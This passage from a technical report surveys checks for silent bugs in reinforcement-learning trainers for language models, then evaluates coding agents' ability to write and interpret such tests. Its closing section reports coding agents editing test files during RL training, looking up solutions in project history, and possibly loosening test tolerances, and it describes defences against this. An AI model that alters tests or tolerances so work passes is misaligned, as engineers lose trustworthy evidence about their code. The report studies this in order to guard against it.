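Even familiar invariants would need new conditions. For example, one invariant inferred by TrainCheck requires `zero_grad` to change gradients from nonzero to zero. A correct GRPO trainer without a KL penalty would violate it when the rewards within each group in a batch are equal, because the gradient is already zero.

TrainCheck has no template for checking that importance ratios equal one. Its Consistent relation requires identical hashes, so it can't allow for rounding differences between the current and old log-probabilities. The check would need a relation with a tolerance, and a condition that limits it to the time before the first update on a batch. Users could record the number of updates since sampling, because TrainCheck lets them add their own context to a trace. The examples would also have to vary in how many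 updates they make per batch. If they all made one, TrainCheck might infer that the two log-probabilities are always equal, and then report a fault in every correct trainer that makes several.

**Weight transfer.** The trainer and the rollout engine should hold the same weights after a transfer, but the Consistent relation is a poor way to check this. vLLM merges matrices that the trainer may store separately, so the hashes would differ even after a perfect transfer. Tools like TTrace and EKKA are a better starting point because they rearrange tensors before comparing them. Running EKKA's comparison on an engine that had just received new weights would probably reveal the corrupted Mamba layers in SkyRL as a jump in the error ratio. However, a tolerance designed to ignore rounding could still accept the small but harmful mismatch that Ke and colleagues traced to position embeddings.

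**Sampled data.** A comparison like TTrace's would require both programs to train on the same saved responses, rewards and masks. An error in that data would affect both equally, so TTrace would find no difference. Gou and Lu's step ledger can catch such errors, but they had to write it by hand and define which values should match.

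## Which check catches which class of bug

Tools can infer some invariants from working programs, but engineers still have to write most checks for an RL trainer by hand, and no single check covers every kind of bug. The table below sets the six hand-written checks against the seven bug classes from the first section, using four marks:

- **Documented:** engineers have exposed or measured a real bug of this class with the check. The check may still miss other bugs in the class.
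- **By logic:** no documented case, but at least one fault named in the class definition must change the tested quantity.
- **Sometimes:** the fault shows up only in some configurations, such as under bypass, or only if its effect is large.
- **Missed:** the faults named in the definition leave the tested quantity unchanged.

| Bug class | Ratio of one | Zero KL | Log-probability parity | Gradient and loss equivalence | Mask and boundary assertions | Learning curve |
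|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meaning or precision of log-probabilities | Documented | Sometimes | Documented | Sometimes | Missed | Documented |
| 2. Stale weights or caches | Sometimes | Missed | Documented | Missed | Missed | Sometimes |
| 3. Token alignment and masks | Sometimes | Sometimes | By logic | Sometimes | Documented | Sometimes |
| 4. Loss averaging | Missed | Missed | Missed | Documented | Missed | Sometimes |
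| 5. Gradient accumulation and optimizer state | Missed | Missed | Missed | Documented | Missed | Documented |
| 6. Rewards, advantages and episode boundaries | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Documented | Documented |
| 7. Reference policy and KL penalty | Missed | By logic | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes |
| **Documented or by logic** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **3** |
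| **Sometimes** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **3** | **0** | **4** |
| **Missed** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **2** | **5** | **0** |

The ten documented cells rest on these cases:

- **Ratio of one:** the rounding error in verl-omni.
- **Parity:** MiniMax's low-precision output layer and SkyRL's corrupted weight transfer.
- **Gradient and loss equivalence:** OpenRLHF's averaging bug and DeepSpeed's lost gradients.
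- **Mask and boundary assertions:** the Qwen3 chat template that changes earlier tokens, and the episode returns that Gymnasium logged without their first reward.
- **Learning curve:** ServiceNow's vLLM migration, DeepSpeed's lost gradients again, and the uneven exploration noise that made a verl-omni run collapse.

Three of the ten cases come from image models or simulated control tasks, so there is less evidence for language models than the table suggests.

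### The cells that matter most

**Ratio of one and parity.** The parity test can catch every class of bug that the ratio check can, and it also works under recomputation. The ratio check is still worth having because it takes almost no compute and can run on every batch, while a parity test may run only before training and after upgrades.

**Loss averaging.** Only the gradient and loss test reliably catches these bugs. They can also affect the learning curve, but three runs per version would rarely have revealed the 0.8-point effect in OpenRLHF.

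**Zero KL and the KL penalty.** The zero-KL check catches a wrong reference checkpoint but misses most of the documented bugs in this class, such as the gradient errors Tang and Munos describe. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes another in TRL's GRPO trainer. An option that corrects the KL term with importance ratios used the mean ratio of the whole response instead of the separate ratio for each token that the formula requires, and the training loss still fell normally.

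Suppose two tokens have ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 and KL estimates of 0.1 and 0.3. The correct average of ratio times KL estimate is (1.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3)/2 = 0.15, but the faulty version averages the ratios before multiplying and gives 1 × (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.20. At the start of a run, every ratio is one and every KL estimate is zero, so neither the ratio check nor the KL check can detect the error. The perturbation test can, but only with responses of at least two tokens, because the mean of a single ratio is the ratio itself.

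The learning curve column is the only one without a "missed", but it has the most cells marked "sometimes", because variation between seeds hides small effects.

### A count of classes is not a share of bugs

The parity test covers three classes of bug and the equivalence test covers two, but the parity test won't necessarily catch more bugs. If 60 of 100 real bugs were in loss averaging and gradient accumulation and only 15 were in classes 1 to 3, the equivalence test could catch four times as many as the parity test. Choosing the test that catches more bugs would require knowing how often each class occurs, and the available surveys don't report that.

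*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* comes closest to measuring how often each class of bug occurs. It classified 308 fixed bugs: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Megatron-LM. The most common root causes were API misuse, configuration errors, incorrect implementation and missing preconditions. Each of these causes can produce bugs in any of the seven classes, so their ranking can't be converted into frequencies for the table.

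The survey also covers only bugs that users reported and developers fixed. Crashes are the most common symptom, partly because they are easy to report. A silent error enters the sample only if somebody notices it, so the real proportion of silent errors is probably higher.

One surveyed bug fits none of the seven classes. Colossal-AI's prompt loader kept returning the same prompts instead of moving on to the next batch. A trainer with this bug would still compute every probability, mask, reward and gradient correctly, so it would pass every check except perhaps the learning curve. An assertion that consecutive batches contain different prompt IDs would catch it.

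Two other sources list faults in RL for language models, but neither reports how often each one occurs. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* draws on large training runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. It groups failures into model-state consistency, numerical consistency, expert routing, and training stability. Verma indexes 25 traps by symptom and marks several as silent. In one, verl includes padding in the loss when a response has no end-of-text token. In another, the trainer treats the reward as zero when the reward function returns no value.

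In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to adapt old bug reports into tests for similar functions. They found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74 per cent of which had existed for more than three years. Comparing results between a CPU and a GPU could not have revealed 96 per cent of them. Not all of these bugs would affect training, since they include misleading messages and slow code. But the result suggests that generic comparisons miss many silent errors, and it supports checking against a known answer wherever one exists, because two versions of a program can give the same wrong answer.

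Even accurate frequencies would not measure harm, as *Checking the Checkers* found for errors in the scoring program.

### Mutation testing in older deep RL

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test catches bugs by inserting known faults into a working program and counting how many the test detects. In deep RL, the faulty programs, called *mutants*, usually still train an agent, so researchers have to decide how much the agent's performance must change to count as a detection.

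Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, took their faults from catalogues of real bugs and from earlier mutation tools. Some faults corrupted what the agent received, for instance by adding noise to its rewards or repeating the previous observation. Others changed the learning code, for instance by using the wrong loss function or omitting the end of an episode. The researchers trained 20 agents for each combination of fault, algorithm and task, using PPO and two other algorithms on CartPole (balancing a pole) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). They compared three definitions of detection across 68 combinations:

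| A fault counts as detected if | Detected |
|---|---|
| The faulty agent scores below 90% of a healthy one in at least 80% of 20 pairs | 44 (65%) |
| The rewards of the two groups of agents differ significantly and by at least half a standard deviation | 49 (72%) |
| The reward distribution of faulty agents is further from that of healthy agents than healthy agents' distributions are from each other | 57 (84%) |

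The definitions differ because two agents with different seeds can score differently even without a fault. In one case, noise added to the rewards on CartPole pushed the score below 90 per cent in only a quarter of the pairs, but comparing all the agents' rewards detected the fault. Comparing groups also helps when a fault has a small but consistent effect. All healthy PPO agents scored 500 on CartPole, so the 90 per cent rule would miss a fault that lowered every score to 480, but the two distributions would clearly differ.

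Comparing average rewards works less well when healthy agents vary widely. On LunarLander, healthy agents trained with DQN, one of the other algorithms, averaged 155 with a standard deviation of 84. With 20 agents in each group, a test could reliably detect only drops of about 75 points or more, almost half the average score. The 90 per cent rule detected more faults in this case than the significance test did. The third definition can also respond to a change in the shape of the distribution, as when a fault ruins only a few agents. But a more sensitive definition may raise more false alarms, and you can't tell from a count of detected faults whether it does.

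Faults can also hide each other. Tambon and colleagues combined pairs of the subtler faults and tested the resulting agents in several modified versions of each task. In 22 of 35 cases, they detected the pair in fewer versions than they detected at least one of its faults alone. Testing a check on one fault at a time may therefore overestimate how well it works on a trainer with several bugs.

*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) derived the faults it used as test cases from 2,787 posts and code changes on Stack Exchange and GitHub. It focused on users of established RL libraries, so the eight kinds of fault it implemented are mostly bad settings, such as a wrong discount factor or too little training.

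They trained ten pairs of agents, one healthy and one faulty, using the same seed within each pair. Each agent then attempted a set of starting positions, and they compared the numbers of successes and failures using Fisher's exact test. With 50 positions, for example, 48 successes against 40 would be significant (p = 0.03), but 48 against 41 would just miss the 5 per cent level. A fault counted as detected if the test flagged at least half of the pairs, excluding those in which the healthy agent did worse.

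The starting positions mattered enormously. Thomas and colleagues compared a weak set, in which the healthy agent was most firmly in control, with a strong set that a neural network had selected as likely to cause failures:

| Task and algorithm | Average detection rate, weak set | Average detection rate, strong set |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% |
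| Humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% |

The same problem affects tests of a language-model trainer. For example, a reward test in which every response scores zero can't detect swapped rewards.

Both mutation studies assess faults by the agents' performance, so they bear mainly on the last column of the table. The step ledger that Gou and Lu tested doesn't depend on performance, and it caught far more faults than the learning curves did on the pendulum task. Across all four control tasks, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten when up to 10 per cent of values were wrong, and 33 to 48 per cent when every value was wrong. Comparing a run with ten healthy seeds caught at most 21 per cent of faulty runs unless every value was wrong. This is good evidence that a check on the data can find faults that a learning curve misses, but it covers only one boundary in the program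 and no language models.

### The nearest evidence from a language-model trainer

No published study appears to have tested all six checks by inserting faults into an RL trainer for language models. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors, but it did so in ordinary training programs and with a different kind of check.

*End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026) offers the closest comparison. Zhang adapted verl to use MXFP8, an 8-bit number format, in both the trainer and the rollout engine, and ran into seven failures, five of them silent. Four silent faults reached a training run, and Zhang worked out which of three kinds of check would catch each. The *audit* compares which layers use 8-bit numbers in the trainer and the engine. The *self-check* runs one of the engine's layers on random input and compares the result with a 16-bit calculation. The *alarm* stops training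 if the engine's probabilities are undefined, if their KL divergence from the trainer's exceeds 1, or if, twice in a row, nearly every response reaches the length limit.

| Silent fault | Audit | Self-check | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine used 8-bit numbers for the output layer | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Engine kept some layers in 16-bit | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Engine used old scaling factors after a weight transfer | Missed | Caught | Caught |
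| Engine used an old memory layout for its experts after a transfer | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Some entries come from real runs, and others from tests with simulated engines or from reasoning about how the check works. The audit caught the second fault only because it checked which weights the engine actually held in 8-bit; a comparison of the configured rules found no disagreement.

The results also add a caveat to the parity column of the main table. With the old expert layout, the small model's KL divergence between engine and trainer was 0.047, not far above the 0.037 maximum in a healthy run of another configuration, so a single limit for all configurations would have been hard to set. But without the fault, the same model's KL divergence was 0.0022, so a limit measured on that model would have caught the problem easily.

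The layers left in 16-bit are a harder case. In a separate experiment, matching half of the engine's layers to the trainer's number format lowered the KL divergence by 11 per cent, and matching all of them lowered it by 16 per cent, so the divergence was only about 6 per cent higher with half the layers matched than with all of them. An average over log-probabilities could easily miss such a fault, even with a carefully measured limit, but the audit listed the 56 parameters that disagreed.

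All four faults belong to classes 1 and 2, so they provide no evidence about bugs in masks, rewards or averaging. Zhang specifies a fuller experiment that would insert faults on real hardware and record detections, false alarms, delay and overhead, but has run only parts of it.

### An experiment that would measure the checks

A measurement of the six checks would need faults from every class. Reversing the fixes for real bugs gives the most realistic ones, and a few artificial faults can fill the gaps:

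| Class | Faults to insert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Return raw log-probabilities at a temperature of 0.7; compute the engine's output layer in bfloat16 |
| 2 | Skip a weight transfer; keep the prefix cache after an update |
| 3 | Shift log-probabilities by one token; include tool results in the loss |
| 4 | Average the means of unequal micro-batches |
| 5 | Drop one micro-batch's gradient; store weights in a format that rounds away small updates |
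| 6 | Swap two responses' rewards; mix two prompts in one group |
| 7 | Load an older checkpoint as the reference; put k1 in the loss |

Where possible, each fault should affect one token or response in some runs, 1 per cent of tokens or responses in others, and all of them in the rest. A check that catches a fault only when it affects all of them is much less useful. The experiment also needs a rule for faults that change nothing. In 12 of Gou and Lu's Hopper runs, the fault altered a value that the trainer never read, so the final weights were identical to those of a healthy run. Comparing each faulty trainer's first few updates with the correct ones, on the same saved data, would identify many such cases. Faults in generation or weight transfer would also require comparing the engine's outputs.

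Researchers should choose every tolerance using one set of healthy runs, then measure false alarms on another. The second set should include harmless changes, such as a different seed, micro-batch size or number of GPUs. If none of 60 independent healthy runs triggers an alarm, the false-alarm rate is probably below 5 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 3/60). With no alarms in only ten such runs, the upper limit would be about 26 per cent.

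Every faulty trainer should go through all six checks, starting with the assertions that need no GPU and ending with the learning curve. With ten faults per class and three seeds, the learning-curve test would take 210 runs. At the earlier estimate of 80 GPU hours for a short run of a 7-billion-parameter model, those runs would take about 17,000 GPU hours, so a smaller model is the obvious choice. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* offers another option for mixture-of-experts models, which is to remove some of the experts. This reduced the number of accelerators by 50 to 87.5 per cent and the resources used per step by a factor of up to 33. The smaller models reproduced the direction and trend of failures caused by numerical errors and unstable training, but it is unknown whether they would also reproduce the effects of a wrong mask.

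For each check, the most useful results would be its false-alarm rate, the GPU hours it needs, and the number of faults it catches that every check needing less compute missed. Researchers should report these separately for each class of bug, because an overall percentage would depend on how many faults they chose from each class. To estimate the share of real bugs a check would catch, they could weight the classes by their frequency in a random sample of bug fixes from several trainers. Ten faults per class would give only a rough estimate, since a check that catches all ten could still have a true detection rate of about 70 per cent.

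### An order for testing a trainer

Until such measurements exist, the table and the cost of each check suggest the following order:

| Step | Check | What it needs | Classes it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mask and boundary assertions, with known-answer tests for advantages | A saved conversation and a few invented rewards | 3 and 6 |
| 2 | Gradient and loss equivalence | A small model and at least three unequal micro-batches | 4 and 5 |
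| 3 | Zero KL, followed by the perturbation test | One batch and a toy model | 7 |
| 4 | Ratio of one | The first update on each new batch | 1, under bypass |
| 5 | Log-probability parity, before and after a weight transfer | The trainer and engine together | 2, and 1 under recomputation |
| 6 | Learning curve | One or more long runs | None |

Checking the masks first also makes failures easier to diagnose. A parity test compares only the tokens that the mask selects, so a wrong mask can fill the comparison with padding and make a working engine look faulty.

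Checking the learning curve comes last because it takes a lot of compute and covers no class of bug that the other checks miss. It can still catch bugs outside these classes, such as the repeated prompts in Colossal-AI, and numerical mismatches small enough to pass a parity test but large enough to make a run collapse after hundreds of steps.

If a team has time for only two checks, parity and gradient equivalence together cover five classes of bug, but not rewards or the KL penalty. If the team trains without a KL penalty, only rewards are left uncovered, and the known-answer test for advantages takes a few lines of code and no GPU.

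## Whether coding agents can write and interpret these checks

A team could hand much of this testing to a *coding agent*, a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands. The agent would need four abilities:

1. Choosing an invariant that applies to the trainer and its configuration
2. Writing a test that fails on the bug and passes on correct code
3. Running the test
4. Tracing a failure to its cause

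An agent can have some of these without the others. It may know that splitting a batch must not change the gradient, for instance, and still choose test data that hides the fault. The averaging bug in OpenRLHF and the lost gradients in DeepSpeed show how easily this can happen:

| Micro-batches in the test | Correct trainer | Trainer that averages micro-batch means | Trainer that keeps only the first and last gradients |
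|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal token counts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two, unequal token counts | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Four, equal token counts | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Four, unequal token counts | Passes | Fails | Fails |

All four tests look reasonable, but only the last one catches both bugs.

### Noticing a problem that nobody has described

Choosing an invariant is hardest when nothing seems wrong. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents foresee defects in their own code. It used 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed its task but introduced a defect, and the second fixed it a median of 88 days later. The agent received only a description of the first task, but its code had to pass the tests for both changes.

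On average, eleven models completed the original task 60.7 per cent of the time, but they completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both 24.5 per cent of the time. On average, the models did both 18.5 per cent of the time for defects that raise an error and 12.5 per cent for those that silently give a wrong result.

In one task, the agent had to make a Python library run a user's function before validating the fields of a class instead of after. Users often supplied a generator, whose output a program can read only once. With the new order, the library read it twice and got nothing the second time. Storing the output in a tuple prevents this and takes one line, but all eleven models missed it.

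When given a description of the defect, five of the models repaired 91.2 per cent of the defects, whereas the same five had completed the original task and avoided the defect only 19.9 per cent of the time. Failures on the original task lowered the second figure, but they explain only a small part of the gap, because the five models completed about 75 per cent of the original tasks.

Human authors and reviewers had missed every defect in the collection, so the low scores don't show that agents are worse at this than people. The scores do suggest that an agent will work better from a written list of invariants than from a request to make sure the trainer is correct. This is a conjecture, because Patel and colleagues described specific defects, while an invariant describes only a property that a defect might violate. The agent also has to find out which variant of the algorithm the trainer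 is meant to implement, since that determines the correct loss.

### What self-review adds

Patel and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. One was a prompt to consider edge cases, and the other was a review step in which the agent inspected and repaired its finished code. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of original tasks completed, and the second is the percentage completed without the defect:

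| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Self-review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 / 18 | 83 / 32 | 70 / 24 | 70 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 / 25 | 75 / 33 | 68 / 36 | 65 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 / 17 | 45 / 14 | 57 / 18 | 42 / 14 |

Self-review helped Opus 5 avoid more defects, but it also broke working code. The share of original tasks completed fell by 9 percentage points for Opus 5 and by nearly 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt could also lead to broken code. In a task on the networking library aiohttp, it led Opus 5 to anticipate the later repair, but the agent's cleanup changes made the original tests fail.

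Agents may also change code that is already correct. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that its main models, which are small debugging models, left correct programs unchanged only about half of the time (48.0 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 51.6 per cent with 9 billion). Another pair of models, which had seen correct programs during training, reached 73.7 and 71.8 per cent. But they repaired fewer faulty programs than models trained without those examples (50.6 against 55.1 per cent at the smaller size). Larger models may behave differently.

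These results are a reason to ask a reviewing agent for a failing test before a repair. An engineer can run the test to check whether the problem is real, whereas an unnecessary edit to working loss code could introduce a new silent error.

### Writing a test for a known bug

In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can expose a bug when it already knows the bug's type and location. They inserted faults into six Java projects and kept only the faults that made one of the project's own tests fail. They then removed that test and gave an agent up to three attempts to write a new one. In half of the trials, the agent also received a list of the functions that the removed test had run.

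| Agent software | Model | Success without the list | Success with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| OpenCode | GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| OpenHands | Devstral-2-123B | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| OpenCode | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17.1% | 19.3% |

Newer models have replaced most of these models, so current agents would probably do better. The list of functions helped by less than five points because it didn't specify which input to use, what state to set up or what result to check.

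Two of the ten bug types resemble faults in a trainer. An aggregation that skips a count is like a lost gradient, and a value sent to a wrong but valid position in a collection is like a swapped reward. Without the list, Codex exposed 38 of 50 cases of the first type and 30 of 50 of the second.

Longer execution paths made the task harder. For an inverted condition, Codex's success rate fell from 80 per cent when the removed test had run at most 40 functions to 52 per cent when it had run more than 120. A full RL training step probably runs many more, so an agent is more likely to succeed with a test that calls one loss function on made-up numbers than with one that starts the whole trainer.

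A good test must also pass on correct code, because a test that always fails can't distinguish correct code from buggy code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that collections of tasks for coding agents usually check only that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. Such tests can still accept a wrong patch, such as one that handles the reported case but breaks a nearby path that no test covers. Mutation testing would reveal some of these gaps. For example, an engineer who inserted both faults from the opening table would see that a test with two equal micro-batches is too weak.

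### Repairing several bugs at once

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, tested whether agents can run a faulty machine-learning program, find its bugs and repair them. They started with working programs for 22 Kaggle machine-learning competitions and had an agent insert bugs in data loading, the model, training or evaluation. An automatic check kept a buggy program only if it crashed or its score got worse by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation, or by at least 10 per cent if that variation was unknown.

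Some inserted changes look like bugs but have no effect, so another agent verified each one in two stages. It first undid the changes step by step until the original score returned, then applied each change alone to the clean program and measured its effect. In the initial set, 97 of the 364 changes did not materially affect the test score. The benchmark's three easier levels, which have 1, 5 or 10 bugs per program, exclude all but four of these 97. The hardest level has 23 to 60 bugs per program, and its programs are about twice as long.

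The agent under test received the faulty program, a description of the competition and the score that the clean program should reach. It could run any command and edit any file. Wu and colleagues counted the result as a *full repair* only if it met three conditions:

1. The score was at least 99 per cent as good as the clean program's.
2. The program still ran the files that had contained bugs, so the agent could not simply bypass them.
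3. A language model compared each bug with the original code and judged that the agent had properly fixed it.

The two strongest models had these results:

| Bugs per program | Opus 5.5: full repairs | Opus 5.5: average score recovered | Opus 5.5: bugs fixed | Sonnet 5.5: full repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% | 80.9% | 31.8% |
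| 23–60 | 9.1% | 77.8% | 54.9% | 0% |

The rate of full repairs fell much faster than the share of bugs fixed because a repair fails if even one bug remains. Claude Opus 5.5 was only slightly worse at fixing each bug when there were ten instead of five, but it had more chances to miss one. If it had an independent 80.9 per cent chance of fixing each of ten bugs, it would fix all ten 12 per cent of the time, close to the observed 13.6 per cent.

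Each model attempted each program once, so comparisons between models are uncertain. Sonnet 5.5 fully repaired seven of ten bugs and Opus 5.5 repaired three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues turned off extended thinking for the Claude models, which may have lowered their scores.

A 9-billion-parameter model reran the program after its last edit in most attempts, both before and after it was trained for this task. Its fix rate on ten bugs rose from 15.0 per cent to 80.9 per cent with training, so running the program was not the main obstacle.

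### A good score with bugs still in the code

In the ten-bug tests, Opus 5.5 restored 14 of the 22 programs to at least 99 per cent of the clean version's score, but it fully repaired only three of those 14. An agent that stopped once the score looked right would have left at least one bug in the other 11, or in slightly fewer if the judging model made mistakes. Agents can compensate for a remaining bug by improving something else. In 10 of the 22 programs, Opus 5.5's version ranked higher than the clean one.

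A larger experiment with 190 other programs found a smaller gap. With ten inserted edits, Claude Opus 5 restored the original score in 69 per cent of runs, and in 53 per cent it also removed the verified bugs. When Wu and colleagues accepted any score at least 96 per cent as good as the original, these figures rose to 98 and 78 per cent. The looser limit also accepted more runs that left bugs in the code.

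An agent asked to make an RL trainer's reward curve match the reference could adjust the learning rate, batch size or clip interval until the two match, without finding the bug. This is a reason to give the agent a list of tests that must pass and to use the curve only as a final check.

The agents in BuggyMLE also had a target score, which a team writing a new RL trainer or trying a new dataset usually lacks. After the trained 9-billion-parameter model repaired seven of the ten bugs in one program, its loss was 0.4289 instead of the expected 0.4156, so it kept searching until it found the other three. Without a target score, a team can still give the agent exact targets for intermediate quantities, such as a KL divergence of zero at initialization.

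BuggyMLE also leaves out bugs with small effects. OpenRLHF's averaging bug lowered the benchmark score by one to two standard deviations, so the three-standard-deviation rule would have excluded that bug. The repair rates are therefore weak evidence about how agents would handle the faults that invariant checks are most useful for catching.

### Bugs that the validation score misses

A program usually estimates its accuracy on *validation data*, which is labelled data held out from training. Wu and colleagues call a bug silent if it leaves this score unchanged and damages only the predictions for the final test. They examined the repairs of ten models bug by bug, and all ten fixed a smaller share of silent bugs than of visible ones.

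In one example, the program's label numbers were off by one. Its validation score was 0.953, but its test score was 0.017. The agent could run the validation data through the code that writes the test predictions and check that the score is still 0.953. This simple invariant check would expose the error if it was in that code.

Another program added random noise to its test predictions. Its validation score was 0.804 instead of the expected 0.809, and the untrained 9-billion-parameter model treated this small gap as the bug. It spent 43 turns adjusting the text processing and never opened the file containing the fault. The trained version inspected the code that writes the predictions and removed the noise by its sixth turn.

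The bugs that looked most like honest mistakes were also the hardest to repair. A program that identifies dog breeds switched its model to training mode only once, before the first of 45 passes through the data. Validation then switched the model to evaluation mode, so some of its internal statistics stayed frozen for the other 44 passes. A machine-learning practitioner judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs to be plausible in real code.

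All of these programs use supervised learning on fixed datasets. None has a rollout engine, an importance ratio or a KL penalty, so the results apply to RL trainers only by analogy.

### Evidence closer to RL trainers

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a benchmark of silent training bugs that is closer to this kind of work. In one task, an optimizer reuses old state after a gradient disappears. In another, a pass through the data ends without processing any batch, and in a third, a mixture-of-experts run omits its auxiliary loss from the reported total. The agent has to reproduce the bug, repair it and run a command that demonstrates the repair. A hidden test checks the repaired program, and a language model reads the patch and the log, so a convincing explanation without a working repair doesn't pass.

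This design covers most of what a trainer's developers would need from an agent. The optimizer task belongs to class 5, and an RL trainer could have the same bug. The benchmark's grading method would also suit tests of log-probabilities or masks, because a diagnosis that looks correct is not enough without a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

Language models have already helped with RL trainers and the libraries they depend on. Examples are the automated review that caught SkyRL's wrongly logged loss, the search for silent bugs in PyTorch, and EKKA. In each case the model had a narrow task, and people or other programs could check the result. The SkyRL example is a single success, though, so we can't tell from it how many errors such reviewers miss.

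### Interpreting a mean ratio of one and a high clip fraction

Suppose an agent monitors a trainer with ε = 0.2 and reads a mean importance ratio of 1.00 and a clip fraction of 50 per cent. These readings don't establish that the log-probabilities match or that the learning rate is too high, though the agent might infer the first from the correct mean ratio and the second from the high clip fraction.

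A large mismatch between the rollout engine and the trainer can produce an average probability ratio of one and clipping on half of the tokens before any update. If the rollout engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trainer gives them 0.65 and 0.35, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.7. Their average is one, but both are outside the clipping interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping affects the loss when the ratio is 1.3 and the advantage is positive, or when the ratio is 0.7 and the advantage is negative. If positive and negative advantages are equally common for each token, this applies to half of the tokens.

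The two readings do allow some conclusions:

- Many individual ratios are far from one, so the agent should look at the largest log-ratio and the distribution of ratios.
- The trainer isn't using a detached copy of the current log-probabilities as the old ones, because then every ratio would be one and the clip fraction would be zero.
- The engine probably sampled from a distribution close to the one in the denominator, because otherwise the mean would usually have moved away from one.

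To find the cause, the agent needs to know when the trainer recorded the numbers and where the old log-probabilities came from:

| When the trainer recorded the numbers | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| First mini-batch, recomputation | Two trainer passes with the same weights disagree | Turn off dropout and score the batch twice |
| First mini-batch, bypass, synchronous training | The engine and trainer disagree, or the engine has old weights or caches | Run a parity test, then repeat it with prefix caching off |
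| First mini-batch, bypass, asynchronous training | Any of the previous row's causes, or a normal lag between weights | Score each response with the weights that generated it |
| Later mini-batch | Large updates, or any of the causes above | Set the learning rate to zero |

If clipping disappears at a learning rate of zero, changes in the weights caused it. If it continues, the two log-probabilities differ even though the weights are constant, and changing the learning rate will not fix that.

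The agent also has to read the clip settings to interpret the clip fraction. A high clip fraction may be normal with GSPO's much narrower interval but would be alarming with ε at 0.2. For PipelineRL, which used GSPO, comparing with the reference run was more informative than looking at the clip fraction alone.

Raising ε to 0.4 would reduce the clip fraction in the example to zero, because the ratios 1.3 and 0.7 would then be inside the interval, but the engine and trainer would still disagree. Lowering the learning rate can't affect a ratio calculated before the first update. At this stage, the agent should report that individual ratios are far from one and that the mean does not rule out a mismatch, and say which test it will run next.

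### The case for relying on agents

Most of the checks are short, and several need no GPU. Developers have documented many of the expected values and common mistakes. In a lecture on implementing RL, for example, Lambert says wrong masks, stale caches and mismatched shapes are harder bugs than errors in the math. An agent that can read such guides doesn't have to discover the invariants itself.

Trying several versions of a test costs little. Qi and colleagues spent about $8,700 evaluating six agents on 900 cases in two settings, or roughly 80 cents per trial. An agent can also rerun a quick test after every edit, whereas a person might wait until a training run fails. The 91.2 per cent repair rate for described defects suggests that a failing test with a clear message would often be enough for an agent to fix the code, although those defects were not in RL trainers.

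### The case against relying on them

**Agents may change the test.** *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 per cent during RL training, before the developers added defences. Some agents also looked up the solution in the project's history. These agents were rewarded for passing the tests, so the rates may differ in ordinary work. An agent might also raise a tolerance to make a parity test pass; this is conjecture, but it would be a much smaller edit than rewriting a test.

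Loosening a tolerance is sometimes justified, as it was when SkyRL's developer raised the limit in the weight-transfer test. A team can keep its tolerances and reference data where the agent can't edit them, and have a person approve any change. *LEGO-RL* uses a similar defence, withholding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to them.

**The test may share the code's error.** If an agent wrongly assumes that vLLM returns log-probabilities after temperature scaling, it may build that assumption into both the trainer and the test. No one has measured how often this happens in RL trainers. It is plausible, because Claude Opus 5 completed the task without the defect only 36 per cent of the time even after reviewing its own code. People make such mistakes too, as the averaging bug shared by verl and OpenRLHF shows. A second agent may help, but two models can misread the same documentation.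 Working out the expected values by hand is safer, and so is checking that the test fails on a deliberately inserted bug.

**Agents may explain an anomaly away.** Rounding error, random seeds and outdated responses all cause unusual numbers in RL, so an agent can nearly always offer a plausible explanation. How often agents accept such explanations in RL work is also unknown. BuggyMLE includes a related difficulty because many of its bugs came with comments that gave a plausible reason for the faulty line. In the initial set, 46.9 per cent of the bugs in text competitions had such comments.

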